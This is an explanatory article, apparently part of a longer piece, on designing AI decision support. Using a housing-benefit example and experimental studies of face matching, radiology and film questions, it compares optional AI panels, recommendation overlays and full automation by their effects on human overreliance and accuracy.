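**a + (1 − a) × d × h**

Suppose a person who is right 70 percent of the time (h = 0.70) uses an AI that is right 60 percent of the time (a = 0.60). If the person spots every AI error, they reach 88 percent, much better than either alone. If they spot none, they fall to the AI's 60 percent, which is worse than deciding alone. They break even near d = 0.36, so they have to catch more than about a third of the AI's errors to gain anything from consulting it.

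In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent of the errors that researchers had planted. They caught 55 percent when the rating was four points off, but only 29 percent when it was two points off. In the example above, a detection rate of 55 percent would give an accuracy of about 75 percent, while a rate of 29 percent would give 68 percent, slightly worse than deciding alone. The experts were also scoring their agreement with each rating, which may have made them more attentive than people who only want to finish a task.

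Both assumptions make the AI look more helpful than it may be. The experts in *EduPanel* also raised false alarms about 10 percent of the correct ratings. If the person in the example caught 44 percent of errors and accepted all the correct advice, they would reach 72.3 percent accuracy. If they also rejected a tenth of the correct advice and decided those cases without the AI, they would reach only 70.5 percent, losing almost all the benefit.

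The person's and the AI's errors may not be independent either, because a blurred scan or a vague email is hard for both. Suppose the person is still right 70 percent of the time overall, but only half the time on the cases the AI gets wrong. Then even perfect detection of the AI's errors gives only 80 percent accuracy, and the break-even point rises to d = 0.5.

Wrong advice can greatly reduce specialists' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were right, the radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly, whatever their experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced rated 20 percent correctly and the most experienced 46 percent. Suggestions appeared on every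 case, so the experiment does not show how the radiologists would have done if they could have chosen whether to open them.

With a more accurate AI, accepting every suggestion does better than break even, but it still causes some errors. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, someone who would be right 70 percent of the time alone improves to 80 percent by accepting everything it suggests. Yet in 14 of every 100 cases, they follow the AI to a wrong answer when they would have found the right one themselves.

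Making the AI optional limits both the gains and the losses to the cases where the person consults it. In the original example, someone who consults the AI on a random half of the cases will have an accuracy between 65 and 79 percent, instead of between 60 and 88. But people probably don't choose at random. If they consult the AI mainly when they are stuck, their own accuracy on those cases is lower, and even a mediocre AI may help. Experiments that offer advice on request can test whether people choose well.

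A person can also raise d by checking more carefully, but this takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this with AI reviewers looking for wrong figures in AI-written drafts. They caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three, and all of them with nine. People may behave differently, but they face the same choice. In that experiment, a lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contained an error. Someone who opens an AI's suggestion to save a few minutes has little reason to spend 27 minutes checking it, even when a mistake would waste far more time.

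## How does it differ from full automation and from a recommendation overlay?

A split interface, a recommendation overlay and a fully automated system can all use the same AI model. Engineers often compare such designs by their level of automation, or how much of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It covers four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. Each stage can have its own level, so an office might let software collect all the documents while staff analyse them by hand.

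Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, apply this framework to AI decision support and concentrate on analysis and choice. They describe four tiers along a spectrum:

- **Fully human:** the person analyses the case and chooses, perhaps with a checklist or with software that asks questions to prompt reflection.
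- **AI for insight:** the AI does some of the analysis, for example by setting out evidence, but recommends nothing.
- **Human-supervised AI:** the AI analyses the case and picks an answer, and the person reviews it.
- **Fully automated:** the AI also acts, and nobody reviews individual cases.

Holmberg and colleagues argue that designers often automate a decision when they only meant to support it. Once the software recommends an answer, someone whose job was to analyse cases may end up checking the machine's analysis instead.

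Many researchers use a ten-level scale that runs from complete human control to complete AI control, but these levels do not separate a split interface from an overlay. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) puts the usual accept-or-reject recommendation at level 4. The same recommendation inside a closed panel would also be at level 4, because the AI does the same work in both designs. The designs differ in whether the person has to see the result. In Holmberg and colleagues' scheme, someone using a split interface could change tiers between cases, working without AI on one and reviewing a recommendation on the next.

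### One claim, three designs

Suppose a tenant applies for housing benefit under an invented rule that households qualify if their regular income is below £1,500 a month. The tenant regularly earns £1,300, but the latest payslip shows £1,700 because it includes £400 of back pay. The AI treats the £1,700 as regular income and wrongly concludes that the office should refuse the claim.

Under full automation, the software refuses the claim and sends the letter. With an overlay, the officer opens the claim and sees "Refuse: income over limit" above the documents, with buttons to accept or reject. With a split interface, the officer sees the same documents and form as before the office had AI, with a closed panel at the side labelled "AI assessment".

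| | Full automation | Recommendation overlay | Split interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who acts by default** | The software | The officer, by responding to the suggestion | The officer, by working through the claim |
| **What the officer sees first** | Nothing, unless the tenant appeals | The suggested refusal | The tenant's documents |
| **If the officer is inattentive** | The refusal goes out anyway | The officer may click "accept" without checking | The officer decides without the AI, perhaps carelessly |
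| **If the AI is wrong** | The tenant has to appeal | The officer has to spot the back pay after reading the wrong answer | The error has no effect unless the officer opens the panel and believes it |
| **What record remains** | The AI's decision and the data it used | The suggestion and the officer's response | The officer's decision and, if the software logs it, when they opened the panel |

The difference is clearest when people are inattentive. Tired people fall back on habit, and in a split interface their old habit is to read the documents and fill in the form, whereas the easiest habit to acquire in an overlay is clicking "accept".

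An experiment in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) suggests how such a habit could develop. Forty-seven people read 50 short biographies and decided what the subject of each did for a living, with an AI recommendation every time. Over time, they decided faster, agreed with the AI more and followed more of its wrong advice. Overreliance also grew in a group that did the biographies in ten short sessions at least an hour apart.

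Both groups got a recommendation on every biography, so the experiment can't show whether hiding the advice would have helped. A closed panel offers little protection to an officer who opens it on every claim before reading the documents, because that officer is in effect using an overlay.

A split interface does not protect the tenant from the officer's own mistakes either. A distracted officer may also read £1,700 off the payslip and refuse the claim.

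The office can learn different things from each design's records. In an overlay, a click on "accept" looks the same whether or not the officer checked the payslips. In a split interface, a log of panel openings at least shows which claims officers decided without the AI. The office still couldn't fairly compare those claims with the rest, because officers may open the panel mostly for difficult ones. The log must also include the time of each opening, because an officer who looks after entering a decision is checking it, while one who looks beforehand may be copying the answer. Under full automation, the office has no officer's decision to compare with the AI's, so unless it audits a sample of claims, it will learn of errors mainly from tenants who appeal.

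### Designs near the boundary

In a split interface, the usual route stays unchanged and the AI's result is optional. Some other designs keep one of these defining properties or part of one.

**Advice after the decision** preserves the beginning of the usual route. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with the US Military Academy and the general public, participants identified aircraft as friendly or enemy. Everyone outside the control group then saw a recommendation and either confirmed or changed their answer. This design keeps the first property only up to the initial answer, and it lacks the second because the recommendation always appears. A housing office could turn it into a split interface by treating the officer's first decision as final and adding a button to compare it with the AI's.

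Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, likens an AI that makes recommendations to Bluster, a friend who always announces an answer and then defends it. In Miller's view, delaying the recommendation only makes Bluster pause before speaking. Holmberg and colleagues keep delayed recommendations in the human-supervised tier because the AI still produces its own complete analysis, which people may find hard to reconcile with theirs.

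Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, tried a closer connection, in which the AI's output builds on the person's own reasons for a decision. Such a design is still not a split interface if everyone has to write down their reasons for the AI, because that adds a step to the usual route.

**Evaluative AI** is Miller's alternative to Bluster. It works like Prudence, a friend who asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that lists seven possible diagnoses, with the three most likely in bold. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

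This keeps much of the second property, because the doctor chooses which diagnoses to examine and has no recommendation to accept or reject, but loses the first, because every doctor sees the three diagnoses in bold. The magenta buttons in the 2006 toolbar study changed the usual route in the same way. A split version would leave the original list plain and put the evidence in a separate panel.

Evaluative AI mainly concerns what the AI offers and a split interface concerns how people reach it, so a designer can combine them. In the housing example, the panel could list the tenant's usual £1,300 as evidence for paying and the £1,700 payslip as evidence against. Seeing both figures would give an officer a reason to ask why they differ, which seeing only "Refuse" would not.

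Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested whether evidence without a recommendation affects people differently. They asked 290 people to judge whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no AI, some got recommendations in various forms, and some could explore evidence without a recommendation. The AI was right 70 percent of the time.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people given recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present. Compared with having no AI, a bare recommendation lowered this threshold by 0.19 on the researchers' scale, and one with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Showing evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which could be due to chance. In a benefit office, an officer with a lower threshold for suspecting fraud would catch more fraud but also accuse more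 honest tenants.

Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but a lower threshold is not necessarily worse. People without AI were reluctant to say that a theme was present, and those who saw recommendations were closer to neutral. The experiment also compared kinds of help, but did not compare optional help with compulsory help.

**Handing whole cases to the AI** can preserve both properties until the user chooses the AI. Suppose the officer can either work through a claim as usual or press a button to have the software decide it. The usual route is intact and nobody has to use the AI. But the officer chooses the AI without seeing its answer, and the claim is then fully automated. In the example, the wrong refusal would go out before anyone could reject it. In a split interface, the officer could read the AI's assessment and then go back to the documents.

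It also matters who chooses the cases. If a manager sends every claim of a certain type to the AI, the officers have no choice, and neither property remains for those claims. Software can also control when people get advice. In one condition of *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), the AI gave advice on six of eight tasks and none on the other two. People decided those two on their own, as they would on the usual route, but the design lacks the second property because the software determined which tasks came without advice.

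### When automation is better

Holmberg and colleagues accept that a high level of automation can help when the stakes are low or time is short. In a housing office, recalculating thousands of existing awards after a small change in the official rates would be a good candidate. The arithmetic is the same each time, and the office can correct an error in the next payment. Asking officers to open a panel for each award would add work without giving them much to judge.

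Deadlines can rule out a split interface even when the stakes are high. The aircraft experiment used time limits of 7 and 10 seconds, and deciding whether to open a panel, opening it and reading the contents could take up most of that time. If a decision has to happen faster than a person can respond, it can only be automated or not made at all.

Another argument is based on accuracy. Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating an AI's advice as new evidence when it partly repeats what the person already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that, if people make this mistake when combining advice with their own knowledge, a sufficiently capable AI working alone is more accurate than either a person using its advice or a person working alone.

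In the housing claim, suppose the officer starts with even odds that the tenant's income is over the limit, and the £1,700 payslip raises them to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. The AI has read the same payslip and also reports 3 to 1. If the officer counts this as independent evidence, they multiply the two odds together and get 9 to 1, or 90 percent. The odds should have stayed at 3 to 1, because both estimates rely on the same payslip.

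When the person's and the AI's information overlaps heavily, automation is the better choice in the model as soon as the AI is more capable than the person. With moderate overlap, the AI must be more capable by a wider margin, because an assisted person does better than an AI that only matches human ability. The advantage of automation in this model is due entirely to correlation neglect. Better training, or an interface that separates the AI's new information from what the person already has, would therefore extend the range in which keeping a person involved improves accuracy.

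Even if the AI is optional, an officer who opens the panel can count the payslip twice just as easily. To prevent this, the panel would have to show where the AI's figure came from. The model also covers only accuracy. An office might still want an officer to make the decision, because a tenant is entitled to an explanation from someone responsible for it.

### When an overlay is better

An overlay shows good advice even to people who would not have asked for it. Suppose an officer overlooks a child in the household and awards too little. The officer doesn't notice the mistake and so has no reason to open a panel for advice, but an overlay would show the correct amount anyway. A split interface works best when people can tell that they need help, which is hardest when they are confident in a wrong answer.

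The design of the abstention experiment made this kind of loss possible because the AI was always right, so each time it gave no recommendation, it withheld correct advice. Some evidence also suggests that removing recommendations increases underreliance. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found slightly more underreliance among people given evidence for and against their options than among people given recommendations, although the people given evidence made more accurate decisions.

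Speed is another advantage of recommendations. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people given bare recommendations averaged 28.9 seconds, faster than every other group, including those with no AI. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds and were not significantly more accurate. An office with a long queue of simple claims could reasonably prefer the faster design. Miller also accepts that recommendations may be best for decisions at scale, and intends evaluative AI for less frequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore.

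Overlays seem to work best on easy decisions. In another of Zhang's experiments, 200 people again judged occupations from biographies, and they relied on the AI less appropriately when the decision was harder. Explaining what the AI had based its answer on reduced overreliance in easy cases but helped less as difficulty increased. Zhang suggests that people can use a recommendation as a second opinion when they have some idea of the answer, but have little to judge it by when they don't.

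Experts may not need a second opinion on easy cases. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that highly trained users often complain about alerts for problems they already know about, while getting little help with the complex cases where they want it. Professional pilots told Zhang and colleagues that they would not trust an AI blindly, but they also rejected having to judge each of its recommendations. Zhang describes this review as a second task on top of the decision. An overlay adds that task to every case, and people who reject its advice may also worry about being blamed if they turn out to be wrong.

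A designer can limit this burden by interrupting people only for the most important warnings. In the housing office, the software could leave its general assessment in the closed panel but display a warning if the officer is about to save an award that omits a child named on the claim. The officer could not choose whether to see the warning, so that part of the design would no longer be split. The interruption would be worthwhile if officers often made this mistake without noticing and the software rarely raised a false alarm.

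## Do people follow wrong advice less often when the AI is optional?

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested an optional AI on a task in which its mistakes could mislead people. The 199 participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with a similar flavour and less carbohydrate, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI found the right ingredient to remove in 75 percent of the meals. In the rest, it suggested replacing an ingredient that contained little carbohydrate.

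Buçinca and colleagues compared working without AI, two ordinary overlays that showed recommendations with explanations, and three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to interrupt people and make them think before they accept advice. One forcing design made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third offered advice on request, showing the suggestion only when they clicked a button. The third fits the definition poorly because a button doesn't interrupt anyone, but the researchers called it a light form of forcing and expected people to think harder about advice they had chosen to see.

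When the AI was wrong, people removed the ingredient it suggested 64 percent of the time with the overlays and 48 percent of the time with the three forcing designs taken together. They found the right ingredient in 8 percent of these meals with the overlays, 27 percent with forcing and 49 percent with no AI, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost with the overlays. On the whole task, which included choosing the replacement, overreliance fell from 30 to 26 percent, a small drop that was not significant. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, people made the best swap about equally often with the overlays and with forcing.

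None of these figures is for advice on request alone. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs and published only their combined results. They analysed 663 decisions on which the AI was wrong, three from each person in each of five designs, or about 44 people per design. With so few people, a real difference could easily go undetected. Advice on request may have worked as well as making people answer first, or it may have done very little while the other two designs produced the drop.

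### Who liked it and who benefited

The experiment is also known for a trade-off between how well a design worked and how much people liked it. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the overlays (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). On average, they also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences were not significant. The main evidence for the trade-off is a correlation: when the AI was wrong, people did better with designs they liked and trusted less. The designs that made people think may also have been unpleasant to use, or people may have trusted the AI less because they caught its mistakes.

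Buçinca and colleagues then split the participants in half by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking. In the higher half, forcing reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient from 77 to 57 percent. In the lower half, it fell from 50 to 37 percent, which was not significant. On the whole task, only the higher half got significantly more answers right with forcing when the AI was wrong.

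The researchers concluded that forcing mostly helped people who already enjoyed thinking. This conclusion is uncertain because they did not report a test of whether the two groups improved by different amounts. When choosing an ingredient, people who enjoyed thinking less were right 17 percentage points more often with forcing, close to the 21-point gain in the other group. They also made many more mistakes of their own, which left fewer answers that could match the AI's, so the keen thinkers' high starting figure of 77 percent does not mean that they were more gullible.

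Later evidence on forcing is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the AI's influence on psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

### Matching faces

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested advice on request by itself. Participants looked at two photographs and decided whether they showed the same man, much as a border officer compares a traveller with a passport. The AI was a real face-recognition model that judged about 92.5 percent of the pairs correctly. Participants knew it could be wrong, but not how often, and never learned whether their own answers were right. The researchers preregistered all three experiments, meaning they recorded their plans beforehand.

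In the experiment on advice given on request, 80 people each judged 160 pairs of face photographs. For half of the pairs, the AI's verdict ("match" or "mismatch") was on screen from the start. For the other half, it stayed hidden unless the person pressed a key. This is fairly close to a split interface, since people could judge those pairs without seeing the AI's verdict. The main difference is that they had no familiar way of doing the task, because most people do not match photographs as part of their job.

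When the verdict was optional, people asked for it on 26.5 percent of the pairs. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. They did slightly better with the verdict on screen from the start when the AI was right (p = .049, just under the usual cut-off), and somewhat better with advice on request when it was wrong, though the second difference was not significant. The AI was wrong on only 12 of the pairs each person judged, six in each arrangement, so a real effect could have gone undetected.

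People may have followed wrong advice less often when the verdict was hidden. Kokje and colleagues found that the effect of hiding it differed between right and wrong verdicts (p = .014), which is consistent with people missing a little good advice and avoiding some bad advice.

The researchers published these results as odds ratios. For a typical person and pair of faces, their figures convert to roughly these shares of correct answers:

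| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict on screen from the start** | 96% | 70% |
| **Verdict on request, all pairs** | 95% | 77% |
| **Verdict on request, person asked** | 97% | 62% |
| **Verdict on request, person did not ask** | 94% | 81% |

When the AI was wrong, people who had asked for its verdict did worse than people who had not (bottom two rows). On average, they also did worse than people who saw the verdict automatically, but Kokje and colleagues found that this difference was not significant. Asking may not itself make people more likely to follow wrong advice, because the results could also reflect when people choose to ask.

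### People ask when they are unsure

People chose which pairs to ask about. Kokje and colleagues think people asked when they could not decide, and someone who cannot decide is likely to follow advice whether or not they asked for it. The pairs that people asked about were therefore probably harder than the rest, so comparing them with other pairs mixes the effect of asking with the effect of difficulty.

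An invented example shows how much this can distort the results. Suppose the AI is wrong in 100 cases, 50 easy and 50 hard. People who see the wrong advice follow it in 20 percent of the easy cases and 50 percent of the hard ones, whether or not they asked for it. People who do not see it make the same mistake on their own in 10 percent of the easy cases and 30 percent of the hard ones. When people have to request the advice, they do so in 10 of the 50 easy cases and 40 of the 50 hard ones.

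| Final answers that match the AI's wrong one | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice always shown** | 10 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 35 of 100 (35%) |
| **On request, person asked** | 2 of 10 | 20 of 40 | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| **On request, person did not ask** | 4 of 40 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| **On request, total** | 6 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 29 of 100 (29%) |

In the example, people who asked for the AI's advice ended up with its wrong answer 44 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent when the advice was always there. The overall rate is higher only because people asked mostly about hard cases. The example assumes that asking doesn't make people more credulous, and the rates with optional and constant advice are identical within the easy cases and within the hard cases.

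Comparing the cases in which people asked for the advice with those in which they did not also overstates its effect. People made the mistake in 44 percent of the 50 cases in which they asked. Without the advice, they would have made it in 13 of those cases (1 easy and 12 hard), or 26 percent, so the advice added 18 percentage points to the error rate. The comparison instead gives 30 points, the difference between 44 percent and the 14 percent error rate in the cases in which they did not ask.

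A fair comparison includes every case in each arrangement, whether or not the person asked for advice. In the example, the share of wrong answers falls from 35 percent to 29 percent when advice is on request, because people see less of it. They are no better at judging the advice they do see.

In the face-matching experiment, the fair comparison is between the top two rows of the earlier table. People were correct 70 percent of the time when the verdict was always visible and 77 percent when it was available on request. This sizeable difference favors showing the verdict on request, but there were too few wrong verdicts to be sure that it is real.

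People who ask for advice may differ from those who don't, and so may the cases they ask about. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) offered optional help with prescribing exercise. People with a high need for cognition were more than twice as eager to request it as people with a low need for cognition. Comparing answers with and without requested advice in such a study therefore partly compares two kinds of people.

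*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting game designed to measure separately whether people look at advice and how much they follow it. Participants act as city managers. In one part, advice appears automatically, and the researchers measure how far people revise their first forecast. In another, people must enter a code within a time limit to get advice from a personal AI, and the researchers record whether they do. The automatic part lets the researchers see how people respond to advice they did not choose to see, which they could not learn from requests alone.

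### Optional scores and compulsory second looks

Kokje and colleagues ran another experiment in which the AI's verdict was always visible and only a similarity score was optional. The AI called a pair a match if the score was above 60%. This was a recommendation overlay with optional supporting detail, so it provides little evidence about an optional AI. The selection problem still arises, though, because participants chose whether to see the score.

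The 77 participants asked for the score on 12.6 percent of the pairs. They asked more often when the verdict was wrong (19.9 percent) than when it was right (12.0 percent), so they seem to have had some sense of when to doubt it. Making the score optional did not significantly affect their accuracy, whether the verdict was right or wrong.

When people had asked for the score, they agreed with the AI less often than when the score appeared automatically. This made them significantly less accurate when the AI's verdict was right, and more accurate on average, though not significantly, when it was wrong. Kokje and colleagues conclude that asking for the score reduced overreliance, and stress that people saw the same information either way. However, the pairs they saw it for were different. If people asked because they already doubted the verdict, as the researchers suggest, they would probably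 have followed it less often even without a score.

In the last face-matching experiment, users could not choose whether to see the AI's verdict. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs without AI and 40 with the verdict on screen from the start. For another 40, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer, which they could then change.

People did better with either kind of AI help than without it. The two kinds did not differ significantly in accuracy. It was 93.2 percent when the AI's verdict appeared only after a disagreement and, going by the published breakdown of decisions, about 92.3 percent when the verdict appeared from the start. Showing the verdict only after a disagreement worked better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong.

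That second result is surprising, because answering first is supposed to protect people from bad advice. By one measure, it did protect them. When people answered correctly and the AI then wrongly contradicted them, they switched to its answer 16 percent of the time. When the AI's verdict was on screen from the start, people's answers agreed with 28 percent of its wrong verdicts.

But the software showed wrong verdicts only to people who had just got the answer right, who are hard to mislead. On another 26 percent of the pairs that the AI got wrong, people had made the same mistake unaided, so there was no disagreement and the software displayed nothing. Including those pairs, people's final answers matched 38 percent of the AI's wrong verdicts, which is worse than the 28 percent with the verdict always visible. Those final answers were all wrong, but most were not overreliance, because people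 had made the mistake before they saw any advice.

Underreliance also depends on which cases are counted. When the software showed its verdict only after a disagreement, people rejected 41 percent of the right verdicts they saw, compared with about 6 percent when they saw the verdict from the start. Here too, the software had selected the difficult cases, because it showed a right verdict only to people who had already answered wrongly. As a share of all decisions, rejections of right advice fell from 5.6 to 4.0 percent.

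Kokje and colleagues conclude from their three experiments that hiding or delaying advice may reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance. The experiment with advice on request gives some support for this, because people did slightly worse when good advice was hidden. In the experiment with second looks, people rejected good advice less often overall, but they got no warning when the AI made the same mistake they did.

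### When people can say "I don't know"

In the face-matching task, everyone had to answer. Outside the laboratory, people can often say they do not know, and bad advice may tempt them to answer anyway. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, who could always decline to answer. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI model almost always answered wrongly.

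Two of the experiments differed in whether the AI was optional. In Study 3 (843 people), participants with access to the AI saw its answer only if they asked for it. In Study 4 (853 other people), the AI's answer appeared automatically. Both studies also had groups with no AI. Half of the participants in each study gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know".

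| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right answers, without AI | Right answers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On request, no money** | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| **On request, money** | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| **Automatic, no money** | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| **Automatic, money** | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers and made people miss many questions they would have got right without it. Making the AI optional did little to prevent either effect, probably because people used it so often that optional access was not very different from having it always open. On average, they consulted it on 5.27 of the six questions when no money was involved and 4.53 when it was.

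Money made people more careful. In Study 3, it led them to ask for advice less often and get more answers right. Asking less may not explain the improvement, because money improved answers at least as much in Study 4, where people could not avoid seeing the advice. Money must have led people in Study 4 to reject more of the advice, and it may well have done the same in Study 3.

Within each study, Marcoccia and colleagues randomly assigned people to have access to the AI or not, so the harm from access is well established for these questions. They did not randomly assign people to Study 3 or Study 4, so the participants in the two studies may have differed, although those without AI did about equally well in both. People with AI were right 4 percentage points more often in the optional version when no money was involved, and 2 points more often when it was. The researchers did not test these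 gaps, which might be due to the freedom to ignore the AI, differences between the participants or chance.

We can also compare the studies by applying the payment rule to the percentages in the table. By this measure, people who had to ask for the AI's answer did about 5.5 cents worse per question than people without AI, and people who saw the answer automatically did about 5.8 cents worse. Any benefit from making the AI optional was much smaller than the harm from having it.

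These studies are a harsh test, however, because they used questions chosen to make the AI fail. Participants had no reason to suspect this, and asking a chatbot about a film is usually sensible. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with an AI that is mostly right, so the results do not show how often people would follow its occasional errors.

An optional AI may protect people from wrong advice when they can already do the task. In the face-matching experiment with second looks, people's first answers were right about 88 percent of the time, and in the face-matching experiment with AI on request, they seldom asked for help. On the film questions, people were right only about 27 percent of the time without AI, and they asked for it constantly. People who can do the task avoid the AI's errors by leaving the panel closed, but those who struggle open it and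 are the least able to tell whether its answer is wrong. This is a conjecture, since the tasks differed in many other ways, but it fits what Kokje and colleagues say about why people ask.

### When the software withholds the advice

People also see less advice if the software sometimes gives none, as in the abstention experiment. Participants made eight personal finance decisions, and a comparison group got advice on all eight. Both groups got advice under the same rules on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

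*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports that the effect of the AI sometimes staying silent depended on how people rated their own financial skill. Among the 115 people who rated it highest, 53.3 percent of the recommendations led to a switch if the AI had sometimes been silent, compared with 38.2 percent if it had always given advice. Among the other 340 people, the figures were 68.1 and 73.4 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. How well people actually did on their first answers made no significant difference to the effect.

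Self-rated experts seem to have grown tired of constant advice. When the AI corrected their wrong first answer, those who always got advice accepted the correction 57 percent of the time early on and 41 percent later. Among those who had a break from advice, acceptance rose from 61 to 67 percent. The experts who had a break also reported less mental effort, at 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6 for the others.

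The researchers chose the silent decisions at random and compared everyone in both groups, so the selection problem does not arise here. But the experiment could not measure overreliance, because the advice was always right and switching to it could not make an answer worse. If the advice had been wrong, the same willingness to accept it would have been harmful.

People could also infer something from the AI's silences that they can't infer from a closed panel. They had been told that the AI would give recommendations when its input was likely to help, so they could reasonably take each recommendation as one worth having. When people open a panel themselves, their request reflects only their own uncertainty, not the quality of the advice inside. A designer could combine the two approaches by letting people ask for advice and leaving the panel empty when the AI is likely to be wrong. That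 would remove some bad advice before anyone had to judge it, provided that the system's estimates of its own accuracy were reliable.

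## Are the decisions better?

Letting people complete the whole task without the AI creates a problem when the task is a judgement. A person can work through a case, reach an answer, then open the AI panel and find a different one. Because the AI analysed the case separately, its answer does not take the person's reasons into account, and the person must reconcile the two.

Suppose a housing officer has decided to pay a claim and then reads "Refuse: income over limit" in the panel. If she just keeps her decision or switches to the AI's, only one of the two analyses has contributed to the outcome. To use both, she has to go back through the documents and find out why the two analyses differ, which takes time and means doubting work she thought she had finished. Holmberg and colleagues raise this difficulty about recommendations that appear after a first answer, and it applies equally to a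 panel that people open late.

A designer could avoid this problem by having the panel offer evidence instead of a verdict, giving people help before they make up their minds, or having someone else settle the disagreement. The AI could also decide the cases where its confidence is high and leave the rest to people, so that most cases get only one answer. Researchers have tried versions of all these approaches, but none of their experiments tested a complete split interface.

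### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

The most direct test of the objection comes from medicine. In *Five Degrees of Separation*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues had 14 radiologists judge 240 knee MRI scans as normal or abnormal. For half the scans, the radiologists saw the AI's answer next to the images. For the other half, they recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, then gave a final diagnosis. In another study, the researchers randomly assigned 44 medical professionals to one of the same two arrangements and had them read 20 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity).

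In two more studies, doctors always answered first. In one, 16 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, and in the other, 256 specialists and trainees assessed short endoscopy videos. None of the four studies made the AI optional.

| Correct diagnoses | Knee MRI | Electrocardiograms | Spinal X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor alone** | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| **AI alone** | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
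| **AI's answer shown alongside** | 84% | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |
| **Doctor answers first, then sees the AI's answer** | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| **Second doctor settles disagreements (simulated)** | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

On the knee scans, the radiologists who answered first gained almost nothing from the AI. They agreed with it on 68 percent of the scans both before and after seeing its answers. When they saw its answer alongside the images, they did better than they or the AI did alone. The gap was wider for the electrocardiograms, where people who answered first were less accurate than the AI.

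Both comparisons have weaknesses. The two halves of the MRI study used different scans, and one half may have been harder. In the electrocardiogram study, the group that saw the AI's answers alongside the recordings may have had better readers. Still, the gaps of 7 and 16 percentage points are what we would expect if the objection were right. Answering first is meant to guard against bad advice, but in these studies it seems to have stopped people from taking good advice.

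The X-ray study shows that people can sometimes reconcile two answers well. The orthopaedists and the AI were about equally accurate, and the orthopaedists improved by nine points after they saw its answers. But no group saw the AI's answers from the start, so we don't know whether the orthopaedists would have done even better that way.

Cabitza and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the first doctor never had to reconcile their diagnosis with the AI's. The first doctor makes a diagnosis without seeing the AI's answer. If the two match, the diagnosis stands. Otherwise, a second doctor who doesn't know about either answer makes the final diagnosis.

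Let H be the doctors' accuracy and A the AI's, and assume that their errors are independent and that there are only two possible diagnoses. The final diagnosis is right if the first doctor and the AI are both right, if the AI is right and the second doctor corrects the first, or if the first doctor is right and the second confirms it against the AI. Adding up the three probabilities gives:

**H × A + (1 − H) × A × H + H × (1 − A) × H**

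For the knee scans, with H = 0.76 and A = 0.80, this comes to 0.61 + 0.15 + 0.12, or about 87 percent after rounding. The researchers got the same figure by simulation, drawing doctors' recorded answers at random and combining them with the AI's.

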